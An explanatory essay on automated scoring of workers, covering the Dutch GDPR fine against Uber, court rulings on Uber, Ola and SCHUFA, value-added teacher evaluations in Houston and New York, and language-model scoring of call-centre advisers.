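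In the 2026 decision, the authority found that Uber's systems had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Companies must explain the logic and likely consequences of such decisions, and PPC Land (2026) notes that a message announcing a closed account does not do that. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. It equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

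Uber has appealed, saying it strongly disagrees with the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It added that its decisions about drivers' earnings involve human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal. Uber also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said only a small number of drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

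The regulator accepts that Uber has stopped the violations, and Uber does not deny in its published reply that software alone imposed temporary suspensions. Their direct factual dispute is about permanent deactivation for low ratings. Even if Uber wins on that point, the appeal court would still have to decide how serious the suspensions were.

The figure of 126 deactivated drivers is weaker support for Uber than it looks. The fine seems enormous at about €6.5 million per driver, but the GDPR ties the maximum to turnover so that a penalty also deters large companies. The figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone the fraud software suspended. The authority has not published its own total. A minimum rating also affects drivers who never fall below it, because a driver at 4.65 has good reason to put up with a passenger's insults.

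### Article 22, element by element

The fine is based mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR. This article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU Court of Justice reads the word broadly. Closing an account is an obvious example, but a rating is less obvious because it can be stored for months before anyone acts on it.

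A company cannot avoid the article's rules on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". According to Metikoš's (2023) commentary on the Amsterdam cases, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, European regulators' guidelines require human involvement that is more than symbolic, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Profiling means using software to evaluate personal aspects of someone from their data, and the GDPR's first example is performance at work. Article 22 does not ban profiling as such, as Zwenne (2022), a Dutch law professor, points out in teaching slides. A platform can therefore calculate a driver's rating without breaking the article.

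Permanent deactivation has a legal effect because it ends a contract, and it also cuts off income. A suspension of a few hours is harder to classify as a "similarly significant" effect, since the same guidelines consider, among other things, whether the impact is prolonged. The Dutch authority addressed this by noting that drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. Even a few days without that income can matter a great deal to a driver who pays rent weekly.

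The Court of Justice has ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR, although worded as a right, is a prohibition that applies whether or not a driver invokes it. This matters because a survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could demand a human's involvement when software makes decisions about them.

A company may let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, face further limits. Consent is of little use to Uber, because a driver who must agree in order to work has hardly agreed freely. Uber could more plausibly claim necessity in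 an emergency, such as stopping a driver whom a passenger has just accused of assault. The claim is much less plausible for a low average rating that took months to build up, since a human has time to review it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have taken the decision. If the proposal becomes law, companies in Uber's position would find it easier to argue that an automated decision was necessary, though a person's right to contest the result would matter more.

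### When the score is the decision

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it cited trade secrecy and gave her only an outline. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

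The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. It also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores.

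Under the SCHUFA ruling, if a platform buys a fraud score and nearly always removes the drivers the score flags, the supplier is taking an automated decision, even if an employee of the platform signs off on each removal. SCHUFA involved two organisations, so a platform that calculates its own scores could argue that the case doesn't apply. But the court reasoned that a company should not be able to avoid the article by adding a step, and that reasoning applies equally when one company both calculates the score and removes the driver.

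A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores clearly draws "strongly" on those scores. The court did not say whether 70% would be enough, or how to treat a reviewer who agrees with the score for good reasons. National courts have to decide these questions.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Judges in Amsterdam had already considered human involvement in Uber's own process. In the four drivers' case, Uber said that its software only raised a suspicion of fraud, which employees in Kraków then investigated. *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling, describes a rule that two members of the risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The district court accepted Uber's account in March 2021.

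A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, who had received no further explanation or right to appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court ruled by default, without hearing Uber's defence, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would have ended.

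The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the first result on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it found that Uber had not shown that its employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Describing its protocols was not enough, because Uber could not explain how the employees had influenced these decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

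The fourth driver lost because the court thought it plausible that a human had really been involved in the deactivation. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver beforehand.

The court gave two other rulings that day, on data requests by drivers for Uber and for Ola, a competing ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, reports that several of the companies' processes, including rating drivers, setting prices and assigning rides, met the test for automated decisions, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. The companies had to reveal the factors they used and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for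 a decision. Both companies invoked trade secrets, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had given two drivers more detail about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but no meaningful information about the software. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

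Metikoš welcomes the right to an explanation but criticises its limits. The appeal court held that the right covers only fully automated decisions, so someone whose case a human formally decided cannot use it, even if an algorithm did most of the assessment. In 2020 the Austrian regulator had interpreted the right more broadly. The fourth driver's case shows the effect of the court's narrower view. Because of the interview, both the complaint about an automated decision and the request for information failed.

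### Automated pay and trips

In September 2026 a Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, started a class action that applies Article 22 to drivers' everyday work. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* puts the number of drivers at about 241,000. The class covers any driver who has completed at least one trip through Uber since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

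According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, Uber's software makes unlawful automated decisions each time it sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses which driver gets it. The foundation also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and that it sent data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training on this data, destroy the data behind its models and pay compensation. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

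The foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the losses. Oxera's preliminary report found that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% ended up earning less, with an average loss of £5,337 a year. The claimants paid for the estimate. The data also came from access requests, so drivers who suspected that they were losing money may have been more likely to supply it.

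The pricing claim is harder to win than a deactivation case, because one fare rarely affects anyone significantly. The drivers have to argue that thousands of fares together make up a living. The Court of Appeal's 2023 rulings on pricing and trip allocation help them. Uber's best argument is probably that automation is necessary for the contract, because no human could set the price of every ride in the few seconds available. WIE International denies that any exception applies. A published tariff per kilometre and minute would also work within seconds, without the need to learn what a particular driver is willing to accept. Mohammed Shirwa, a driver in Rotterdam, told the Irish Examiner "It knows you need the job", expressing the fear that Uber's system learns this about drivers.

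### The same driver with a human reviewer

In the earlier example, a driver's rating fell from 4.8 to 4.57 because of an accent, putting it below the platform's minimum of 4.6. If software permanently closes the driver's account overnight, this breaks Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applies.

If the rating and the rule are the same but an employee has to confirm the closure, the decision is still solely automated under the Amsterdam court's reasoning when the employee clicks "confirm" on every file within seconds. In its 2025 draft guidance, the Dutch authority also expects reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to do so when necessary.

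Suppose instead that the employee reviews the case properly. She checks that the ratings are genuine, calls the driver and listens to the explanation about the accent. She cannot tell from the stars which passengers were prejudiced, and she knows that an exception would be unfair to other drivers with the same complaint. She has the authority to keep the account open, but decides that the company's minimum rating is reasonable and closes it. Article 22 no longer prohibits the decision, provided that she did not simply defer to the rating. The driver has lost the same income for the same reason, and under the Amsterdam court's narrow reading may now have less right to an explanation of how the platform calculated the rating.

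The call still has value because the driver could have pointed out that someone else had been using the account, or that half the bad ratings came from one week with a broken heater, and the employee could have changed her mind. It also involved recognition respect, since someone gave weight to the driver's side. How often reviewers change their minds is an empirical question, and a company can satisfy the law with a reviewer who rarely does. The EU's Platform Work Directive has a similar limit, since it requires a human to make any decision to close an account but sets no minimum or maximum for ratings.

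Drivers can use other laws to challenge the minimum rating itself. A driver could claim discrimination, though proving it would require evidence about passengers whom the driver cannot identify. A court might treat the driver as an employee and ask whether the dismissal was fair, or hold that using such ratings breaches the GDPR's separate principle of fairness. The European Data Protection Board lists only Article 22 and the duty to inform as the legal basis for the Dutch fine, and Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, objected that no human had looked at the decisions first. If Uber raised its minimum rating to 4.8 and had a conscientious employee consider each case, Article 22 would give drivers rated below that no ground to object to the new minimum.

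## Houston's value-added scores for teachers

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began scoring teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. It bought the scores from SAS, a software company, and soon made a low score a reason to end a teacher's contract. Like Uber's drivers, the teachers could not find out how the software calculated their scores. But they worked for a public body, so they could challenge the scores under the US Constitution.

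Other states and districts used similar evaluations. According to Education Week (2017), many states passed laws between 2010 and 2015 requiring teacher evaluations to include measures such as pupils' test scores, and teachers' unions filed more than a dozen lawsuits.

### Predicting a pupil's score

A district that judged teachers by their pupils' average marks would favour those in wealthy neighbourhoods, whose pupils arrive with higher marks. A *value-added model* tries to remove this advantage. It predicts each pupil's test score from earlier scores, then credits or blames the teacher for the difference. In its simplest form the model is

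*A* = *a* + *bP* + *cX* + *v* + *e*

where *A* is the pupil's score this year, *P* is last year's score, *X* stands for other facts about the pupil and the class, *v* is the teacher's effect and *e* is everything else. The software estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the results of thousands of pupils. In *Value-Added Modeling* (2015), Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff review the research on such models and report that *b* is typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

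If *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.7, and we leave out *X*, the model predicts 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 62 for a pupil who scored 60 last year. If she scores 58, her gap is −4. The software averages these gaps over the class to get the teacher's value-added score, which might be −2.

Every pupil in that class may have learned a great deal during the year. The score is relative, because the predictions come from what similar pupils achieved under other teachers. If all teachers improved by the same amount, the predictions would rise by that amount too, and nobody's score would change.

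### How much of a score is real

Some of the gap between prediction and result is due to chance. For example, a few pupils may have had a cold on the day of the test. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance (how widely they spread) that reflects real differences between teachers. It ranges from 0, where all the differences between scores are due to chance, to 1, where they are all real.

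Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.4, and teachers' real effects and the errors are both normally distributed. If the scores have a variance of 1, the real effects have a variance of 0.4 and the errors 0.6. On average, only 40% of a teacher's distance from the mean is real, so for a teacher who scores −1, one standard deviation below average, the best estimate of her real effect is −0.4. The uncertainty around that estimate has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or a standard deviation of 0.49. To be better than average, she must be at least 0.4 / 0.49 = 0.82 standard deviations above the estimate, which has a 21% chance.

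If the scores have a reliability of 0.4, a teacher who scores one standard deviation below average has about a one-in-five chance of actually being better than average, although only about a sixth of teachers score that low. Her chance would be 31% with a reliability of 0.2 and 6% with a reliability of 0.7. If teachers' real effects stayed constant, averaging three years of scores would raise the reliability from 0.4 to 0.67, and a teacher whose three-year score was one standard deviation below average would have an 8% chance.

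Researchers can estimate reliability from the correlation between teachers' scores in successive years, which would equal the reliability if real effects did not change and errors were independent. *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (2009), a study of mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts, found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. The studies that Koedel and colleagues reviewed gave correlations of 0.18 to 0.64. The lower figures came mostly from models that compare teachers only within a school or through pupils they share, while simpler models gave 0.47 to 0.64. A reliability of 0.4 is therefore realistic for one year of data, though a little pessimistic for the better models.

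The errors are also larger for some teachers than for others. Stacy, Guarino and colleagues found that the year-to-year correlation in scores was in some cases twice as high for teachers of certain groups of pupils as for teachers of others. A single cut-off therefore carries a different risk of error depending on which pupils a teacher has.

Defenders of the scores reply that next year's score is a poor test of this year's, because it contains errors too. A score with a reliability of 0.4 has a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with the teacher's real effect. Such a score is useful to a district choosing among thousands of teachers, though it is weak evidence about any one of them. Koedel and colleagues add that performance measures for salespeople and baseball players are about as unstable.

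More data does not remove bias, which arises when a model systematically underrates people who teach certain pupils. The best way to check for it is to assign classes to teachers at random and see whether the teachers' earlier value-added scores predict the results. Two such experiments found no significant bias on average, but their samples were too small to rule out a fairly large bias. Ratings also depend on the choice of test. Houston's pupils took two tests in each subject, and teachers' value-added scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.59 in mathematics and 0.50 in reading. Many teachers would have had a different rating if the district had picked the other test.

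In its 2014 *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, the American Statistical Association neither promoted nor condemned particular uses of these models. It warned that large errors make teacher rankings unstable, even with several years of data, and that the scores typically measure correlation, not causation. It also noted that the models do not account for encouraging creativity or helping colleagues, and do not show teachers how to improve.

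Critics often quote the association's estimate that teachers account for only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores. These percentages make teachers' effects look smaller than they are. The effect of a teacher one standard deviation above average is the square root of the teachers' share of the variation, or 0.1 to 0.37 standard deviations of pupils' scores in a single year.

### From test points to dollars

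Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of about one million children in a large American city to their tax records as adults. Pupils whose teacher's value added was one standard deviation higher in a single grade earned 1.3% more at age 28.

The study used this result to estimate the value of a proposal to replace the lowest-scoring 5% of teachers with average ones. These teachers are on average 2.063 standard deviations below the mean. An average 12-year-old's future earnings are worth $522,000 today, after discounting for the years until the child earns them. If the earnings gain lasts a whole career, a year with an average teacher instead of one from the bottom 5% is worth about $522,000 × 2.063 × 1.34%, or roughly $14,500 per pupil. For a class of 28, that is about $407,000.

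A district could gain that much only with perfect knowledge of its teachers. The gain falls to $226,000 with one year of scores and $266,000 with three. It shrinks further as teachers change, averaging $184,000 a year over the following decade. The study compared the gain with the cost of paying all teachers about $700 more a year to make up for the risk of dismissal. Spread over all teachers, the gain was more than ten times that cost.

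The earnings figure comes from comparing classes with similar pupils, and it could be wrong if the pupils differed in ways the records do not show. Chetty and colleagues also tracked what happened when teachers moved between schools. This second method confirmed the effect on college attendance but was too imprecise to give a useful estimate of the effect on earnings. Their data also came from a period when little depended on the scores. Once jobs depend on them, teachers may drill pupils for the test or cheat, which may make the scores less predictive. Chetty and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and on their website, in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021) call value added "one useful input" in identifying great teachers.

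Eric Hanushek, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, put the case more boldly in *Valuing Teachers*, a 2011 Education Next article. He calculated that each year a teacher at the 84th percentile teaches a class of 20 raises the students' combined lifetime earnings by more than $400,000, while a year with a teacher at the 16th percentile lowers them by the same amount. Teachers then earned about $52,000 on average. Hanushek wanted to pay the best much more and "deselect" the least effective. *The Economic Value of Higher Teacher Quality* (Hanushek, 2010) estimated that replacing the bottom 5% to 8% with average teachers could be worth $100 trillion to the United States. That figure is much less certain than the one for a single class, because it assumes that better test results would speed up national growth as they appear to have done in the past.

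The article's calculation puts a price, in Kant's sense, on a year of teaching, although its subtitle is about how much a good teacher is worth. A negative figure makes the price of the work easier to confuse with the worth of the person. A figure of −$400,000 describes only how a teacher's pupils did on tests compared with an average colleague's class, but it may make her look like someone the world would be better off without.

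The conversion also assigns a higher value to the same improvement in teaching when pupils will earn more, because the gain is a percentage of future earnings. Chetty and colleagues found that a better teacher raised the quality of the colleges pupils later attended, measured by graduates' earnings, by $190 for children from the poorer half of families and $380 for those from the richer half. Their policy calculation avoids this problem by using one national average for every child. A district that used local earnings would assign higher values to teachers in rich suburbs.

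### Do the children gain?

The best argument for scoring teachers is that children benefit. Pupils rarely choose their teacher, and if a school keeps a bad one, a new class suffers every year. Amazon's customers, by contrast, lose little if one picker is slow. Even if some dismissals are mistaken, pupils gain on average as long as the teachers who leave are worse than their replacements.

The teacher objects that averages mean little to someone the district dismisses by mistake. Higher pay compensates all teachers for that risk, but it does not repair the career of a teacher who was better than her score. The strength of this objection depends partly on the size of the gain, and the evidence on that is mixed.

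Washington, D.C., went further than other school systems. It combined classroom observations with value-added scores for some teachers, paid large bonuses and dismissed teachers with the lowest ratings. Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, found that when low-rated teachers left, results improved by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. But nationally, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, compared states that reformed their evaluations at different times and found no effect on pupils' achievement on average. One likely reason is that most states still rated nearly all their teachers as satisfactory.

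So pupils can gain when a district acts on its ratings and can find good replacements. This justifies judging teachers, but it gives the district no reason to hide how it judges them. Pupils are also worse off when they lose a good teacher because of a calculation error.

### The secret formula in Houston

Federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith described Houston's system in his 2017 ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. SAS compared the progress of the teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The district classed teachers with a ratio below −2 as ineffective.

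Dividing by the standard error was a sensible precaution, and SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) maintained that the company's models largely followed the statisticians' advice. But the cut-off still separated a teacher at −2.01 from one at −1.99, though the difference between them was not meaningful. If the underlying scores were raw estimates with a reliability of 0.4, a teacher exactly at the cut-off would have had about a one-in-ten chance of being better than average.

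In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals partly on whether the district met it. Between 20% and 26% of the teachers rated ineffective left each year from 2011 to 2014. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, a post on a blog critical of the scores, claims that Houston dismissed 221 teachers over them in one year. The court ruling cites only twelve union members who resigned, retired or changed jobs under threat of termination, and dozens of teachers who accepted severance packages.

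The union and nine teachers relied mainly on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people a fair chance to defend themselves before it takes their property, which includes a teacher's contract. Under earlier rulings, the district also had to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

Nobody outside SAS could verify a teacher's score. Doing so would have required the data behind every teacher's score, and the company treated its software as a trade secret. The district admitted that it never checked the scores, and the teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce them. When someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score. Smith called this "house-of-cards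 fragility".

The closest precedent was a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and the appeals court held that they had a right to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine, while experts disagree about whether value-added scores measure good teaching.

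The district argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could disregard it. Texas law did give teachers a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses. But Smith found it unbelievable that an officer would ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers. Houston formally had human review, but the reviewer could not check the score, which was the most important evidence.

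Smith did not order SAS to publish its formula. He reasoned that the company could keep its secrets, but that a public body could not use them to make such serious decisions.

The right Smith recognised is narrow. It lets teachers check whether SAS followed its own formula with the right data, but does not settle whether the formula measures good teaching. Smith rejected the claim that the scores were too irrational to use, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Courts in Florida and Tennessee had already upheld similar systems, even for teachers whose own subjects had no state test. The ruling was preliminary and allowed the case to go to trial.

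The lawsuit was settled without a trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. The settlement would still allow Houston to use a score that teachers could check. The district also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

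### Sheri Lederman's score

In New York, Sheri Lederman, who had taught in Great Neck, on Long Island, since 1997, persuaded a court to examine her score itself. In 2012–13 the state gave her 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' progress and rated her "Effective". A year later it gave her 1 point and rated her "Ineffective", although her pupils' results had barely changed. Over 60% of them met the state's standard in English and over 70% in mathematics, about twice the state average. The year after that, she was rated "Effective" again.

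New York ranked each pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar earlier scores, which Education Week (2016) points out is not strictly a value-added model. The state defended Lederman's score by arguing that she was confusing achievement with growth. This was a fair point, because pupils can be far ahead of the state average and still progress more slowly than others who started equally far ahead. The state's expert reported that 26 of her 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere.

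Children who already score near the top of a test have little room to improve. One of Lederman's pupils had a near-perfect result in third grade, and the model predicted an even higher one for fourth grade. The pupil got 64 questions right and two wrong, and Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that result.

In May 2016 the trial judge in *Matter of Lederman v King*, Roger McDonough (2016), struck out Lederman's score as arbitrary and capricious. He found convincing evidence of bias against teachers whose pupils were far above or below average, and noted that her small class made the problem worse. The state had not explained why her score fell from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that New York had fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, with 7% rated "Ineffective" however well pupils did across the state. Companies use the same method, called forced ranking,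 on their own staff.

McDonough did not rule on the system as a whole. He considered that question moot because the state had already suspended the use of these scores for employment decisions and created a way to appeal. His ruling changed only Lederman's score. He still examined the measure more closely than Smith did, because New York law let him consider whether a particular result made sense, while the constitutional test in Houston limited Smith to whether a reasonable government could have adopted the system.

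### After the lawsuits

Political decisions reduced the use of such scores more than court rulings did. The Obama administration had pressed states to include pupils' progress in evaluations, but Congress ended that pressure with a new education law in December 2015. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group that favours using pupils' results, counted 43 states that required them in evaluations in 2015 and 30 in 2022. New York stopped requiring districts to use its state tests in evaluations in 2019, and a 2024 law let them drop pupils' results entirely.

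Other places still use value-added scores, sometimes with different consequences. Tennessee kept its SAS scores after winning in court. In 2019 Texas created the Teacher Incentive Allotment, which initially paid districts between $3,000 and $32,000 a year for each teacher they designated as high-performing, based partly on pupils' progress. Most of the money must go to teachers' pay. Missing out on a bonus is less severe than dismissal, but teachers also have less legal protection against it. In one of the Tennessee cases, a federal court held that teachers had no property right in a bonus, so a Texas teacher who misses out because of a calculation error could find it hard to rely on the Houston ruling.

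## Scores that set pay and select people for dismissal

Houston scored its teachers once a year, using their pupils' test results. A call centre can score its staff on every call, because the telephone system already records each one. Until recently, somebody had to listen to a recording to judge it, so managers relied on small samples. Language models can now answer questions about a transcript of each call, and employers use the results to set pay and sometimes to decide whom to dismiss.

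### How software scores a phone call

Amazon, which times its own warehouse workers, also sells call-centre software through its cloud computing business, AWS. The software transcribes a recording and divides the transcript into turns, one for each time the customer or the adviser speaks. It labels the customer's turns positive, neutral or negative and, according to AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens*, counts them to show the customer's mood over the whole call. Google's competing product scores each customer turn from −1 to 1 and, according to Google Cloud, measures only the customer's sentiment.

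A customer's mood is a weak measure of an adviser's work. Suppose a man calls because his internet has been down for a week. His first three turns are angry and score −0.5 each. The adviser fixes the fault, and the customer's last two turns score 0.5 each, so the call averages −0.1. A colleague on the sales desk has a friendly customer who scores 0.5 on all five turns. The first adviser probably did the harder job but gets the lower score. Managers can also search AWS's records for shifts in sentiment during a call. By that measure, the first adviser's call rises by one point and the colleague's stays the same. An employer that insists on scoring sentiment would do better to use the shift, and to compare advisers only with others who take the same kind of call.

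Language models can also assess the adviser directly. A manager writes a form with questions such as whether the adviser tried to check the customer's identity, and the model answers them from the transcript, pointing to the passages it relied on. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* advises against using the model for "highly subjective questions", such as whether the adviser was attentive. Yet the launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now provides generative AI-powered agent performance evaluations (preview)* (2024), promotes the feature with the question of whether an adviser showed empathy while delivering bad news. Empathy is close to a trait of character, and a transcript leaves out the tone of voice in which an adviser shows much of it. (Software that infers a worker's emotions from the voice itself runs into a ban under the EU's AI Act.)

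At first the model only recommended answers, which a manager could change. By December 2024 it could fill in and submit the whole evaluation for every call an adviser took, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024).

### What scoring every call changes

The best argument for scoring every call is that supervisors hear very few. Quality reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). If an adviser takes 400 calls a month and handles 80% of them well, a supervisor who checks 20 calls will get a figure that is typically about 9 percentage points too high or too low, depending on which calls were sampled. The adviser's score could easily go from 85% one month to 75% the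 next without any change in their work. Software that checks all 400 calls removes this error.

As with Houston's teachers, though, more data does not remove systematic errors. If the model scores an adviser too low because of their accent, that bias is present in all 400 calls.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for Observe.AI, a company in the call-centre business, looked for such errors in 18 language models. They took 3,000 real transcripts and made versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as the adviser's name, a religious expression, a mention of a screen reader or a more formal greeting. Another model checked that the meaning was unchanged. The researchers then asked each model the same yes-or-no questions about the adviser's work in both versions and measured how often the answer changed. This share, the *counterfactual flip rate*, ranged from 5.4%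 to 13.0% across the models.

The rate rose as high as 16.4% when the researchers added the adviser's earlier scores to the transcript. The model was supposed to judge one call, but the adviser's record affected its verdict. A supervisor who knows that someone has a poor record may well be prejudiced in the same way, but software can spread that prejudice to every centre that buys it. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

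The flip rate counts changes in either direction, so it does not show that the models mark down women or Muslims. A model that changed one answer in ten at random would have a flip rate of 10% without favouring any group. The adviser would still have reason to object if pay depended on the answers.

Complete records also give managers more evidence to use against people. An adviser who takes 4,800 calls a year and handles 99% of them well still has 48 bad ones. A supervisor who checks 5% of the calls would hear two or three of these, but software can list them all. Call-centre researcher Sean O'Brady argued in an August 2026 interview published by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business that constant tracking is straining the rule in union contracts that employers need just cause to dismiss someone. A file of 48 bad calls looks like just cause unless someone compares it with the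 total number of calls.

### Pay in British call centres

In November 2025, Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in telecoms and finance. They report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026) that 81.3% worked under constant voice recording. They say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the share of advisers with a sentiment score may be lower than 81.3%.

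Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an adviser's pay by up to 40%. For an adviser with a salary of £24,000 and a possible bonus of £3,000, that would be up to £1,200, or 4.4% of total pay. This is still a lot of money for someone on that income to lose because of a score that nobody can explain.

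Some workers saw their scores fall without explanation after employers introduced the software. Managers and software suppliers usually assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it was sensitive to accents or put neurodivergent advisers at a disadvantage. The interviews do not show who is right, and the managers' assurances are also weak evidence because many managers seemed to understand little about how the software worked.

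Workers felt less negative about the tools in centres where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The right to a correction may be the reason, though employers that allow corrections may also treat their staff better in other ways. Elsewhere, workers found it hard to get a review. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. Workers' knowledge of the technology is also limited. In the Communication Workers Union's 2024 survey of its telecoms and finance members (CWU's *T&FS*), 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

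Call centres scored their advisers long before language models came into use. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 workers in Britain and Greece, held in 2022 and early 2023. They worked for BT, a telecoms company, or Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other firms. At BT, software checked whether advisers took their breaks on time, and an adviser who left at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lost points even if a customer had kept them on the line. A worker in Greece described league tables that put everyone in "constant comparison" and made colleagues feel less like a team.

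Grace, who worked at BT, remembered an older adviser who listened to the customer before starting on the paperwork. This made his calls longer, and the company eventually "managed out" a man she considered intelligent. BT used handling time as a proxy for performance, so his way of working counted against him, though some customers probably preferred it. This is one colleague's account, and many of the BT interviewees were union members. Grace and others blamed management more than the software. Dencik and colleagues' main point is that workers saw the technology as a new way to carry out old decisions about speed and cost.

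### IBM Japan's pay reviews

Missing a pay rise because of a bad score costs a worker more than losing a one-time bonus, because later rises build on a lower salary. On a salary of ¥6 million, missing a 2% rise costs ¥120,000 in the first year and at least as much in every later year, unless the employer makes up the difference.

In August 2019 IBM Japan announced that it would use Watson, IBM's AI system, to make proposals to managers in pay reviews. JMITU, a union of metal, manufacturing and IT workers with a branch at the company, asked which items the AI considered and what it proposed, but IBM Japan refused to say. In April 2020 the union took the case to the Tokyo Labour Relations Commission, which hears complaints of unfair labour practices. HRD's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation* reports the union's argument that the AI influenced managers'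 decisions and raised problems of privacy, discrimination and people's tendency to defer to machines.

Japanese law requires employers to bargain with unions in good faith, and JMITU argued in its legal complaint that it could not bargain over pay without knowing how the company set it. The commission therefore did not have to decide whether Watson's proposals were fair.

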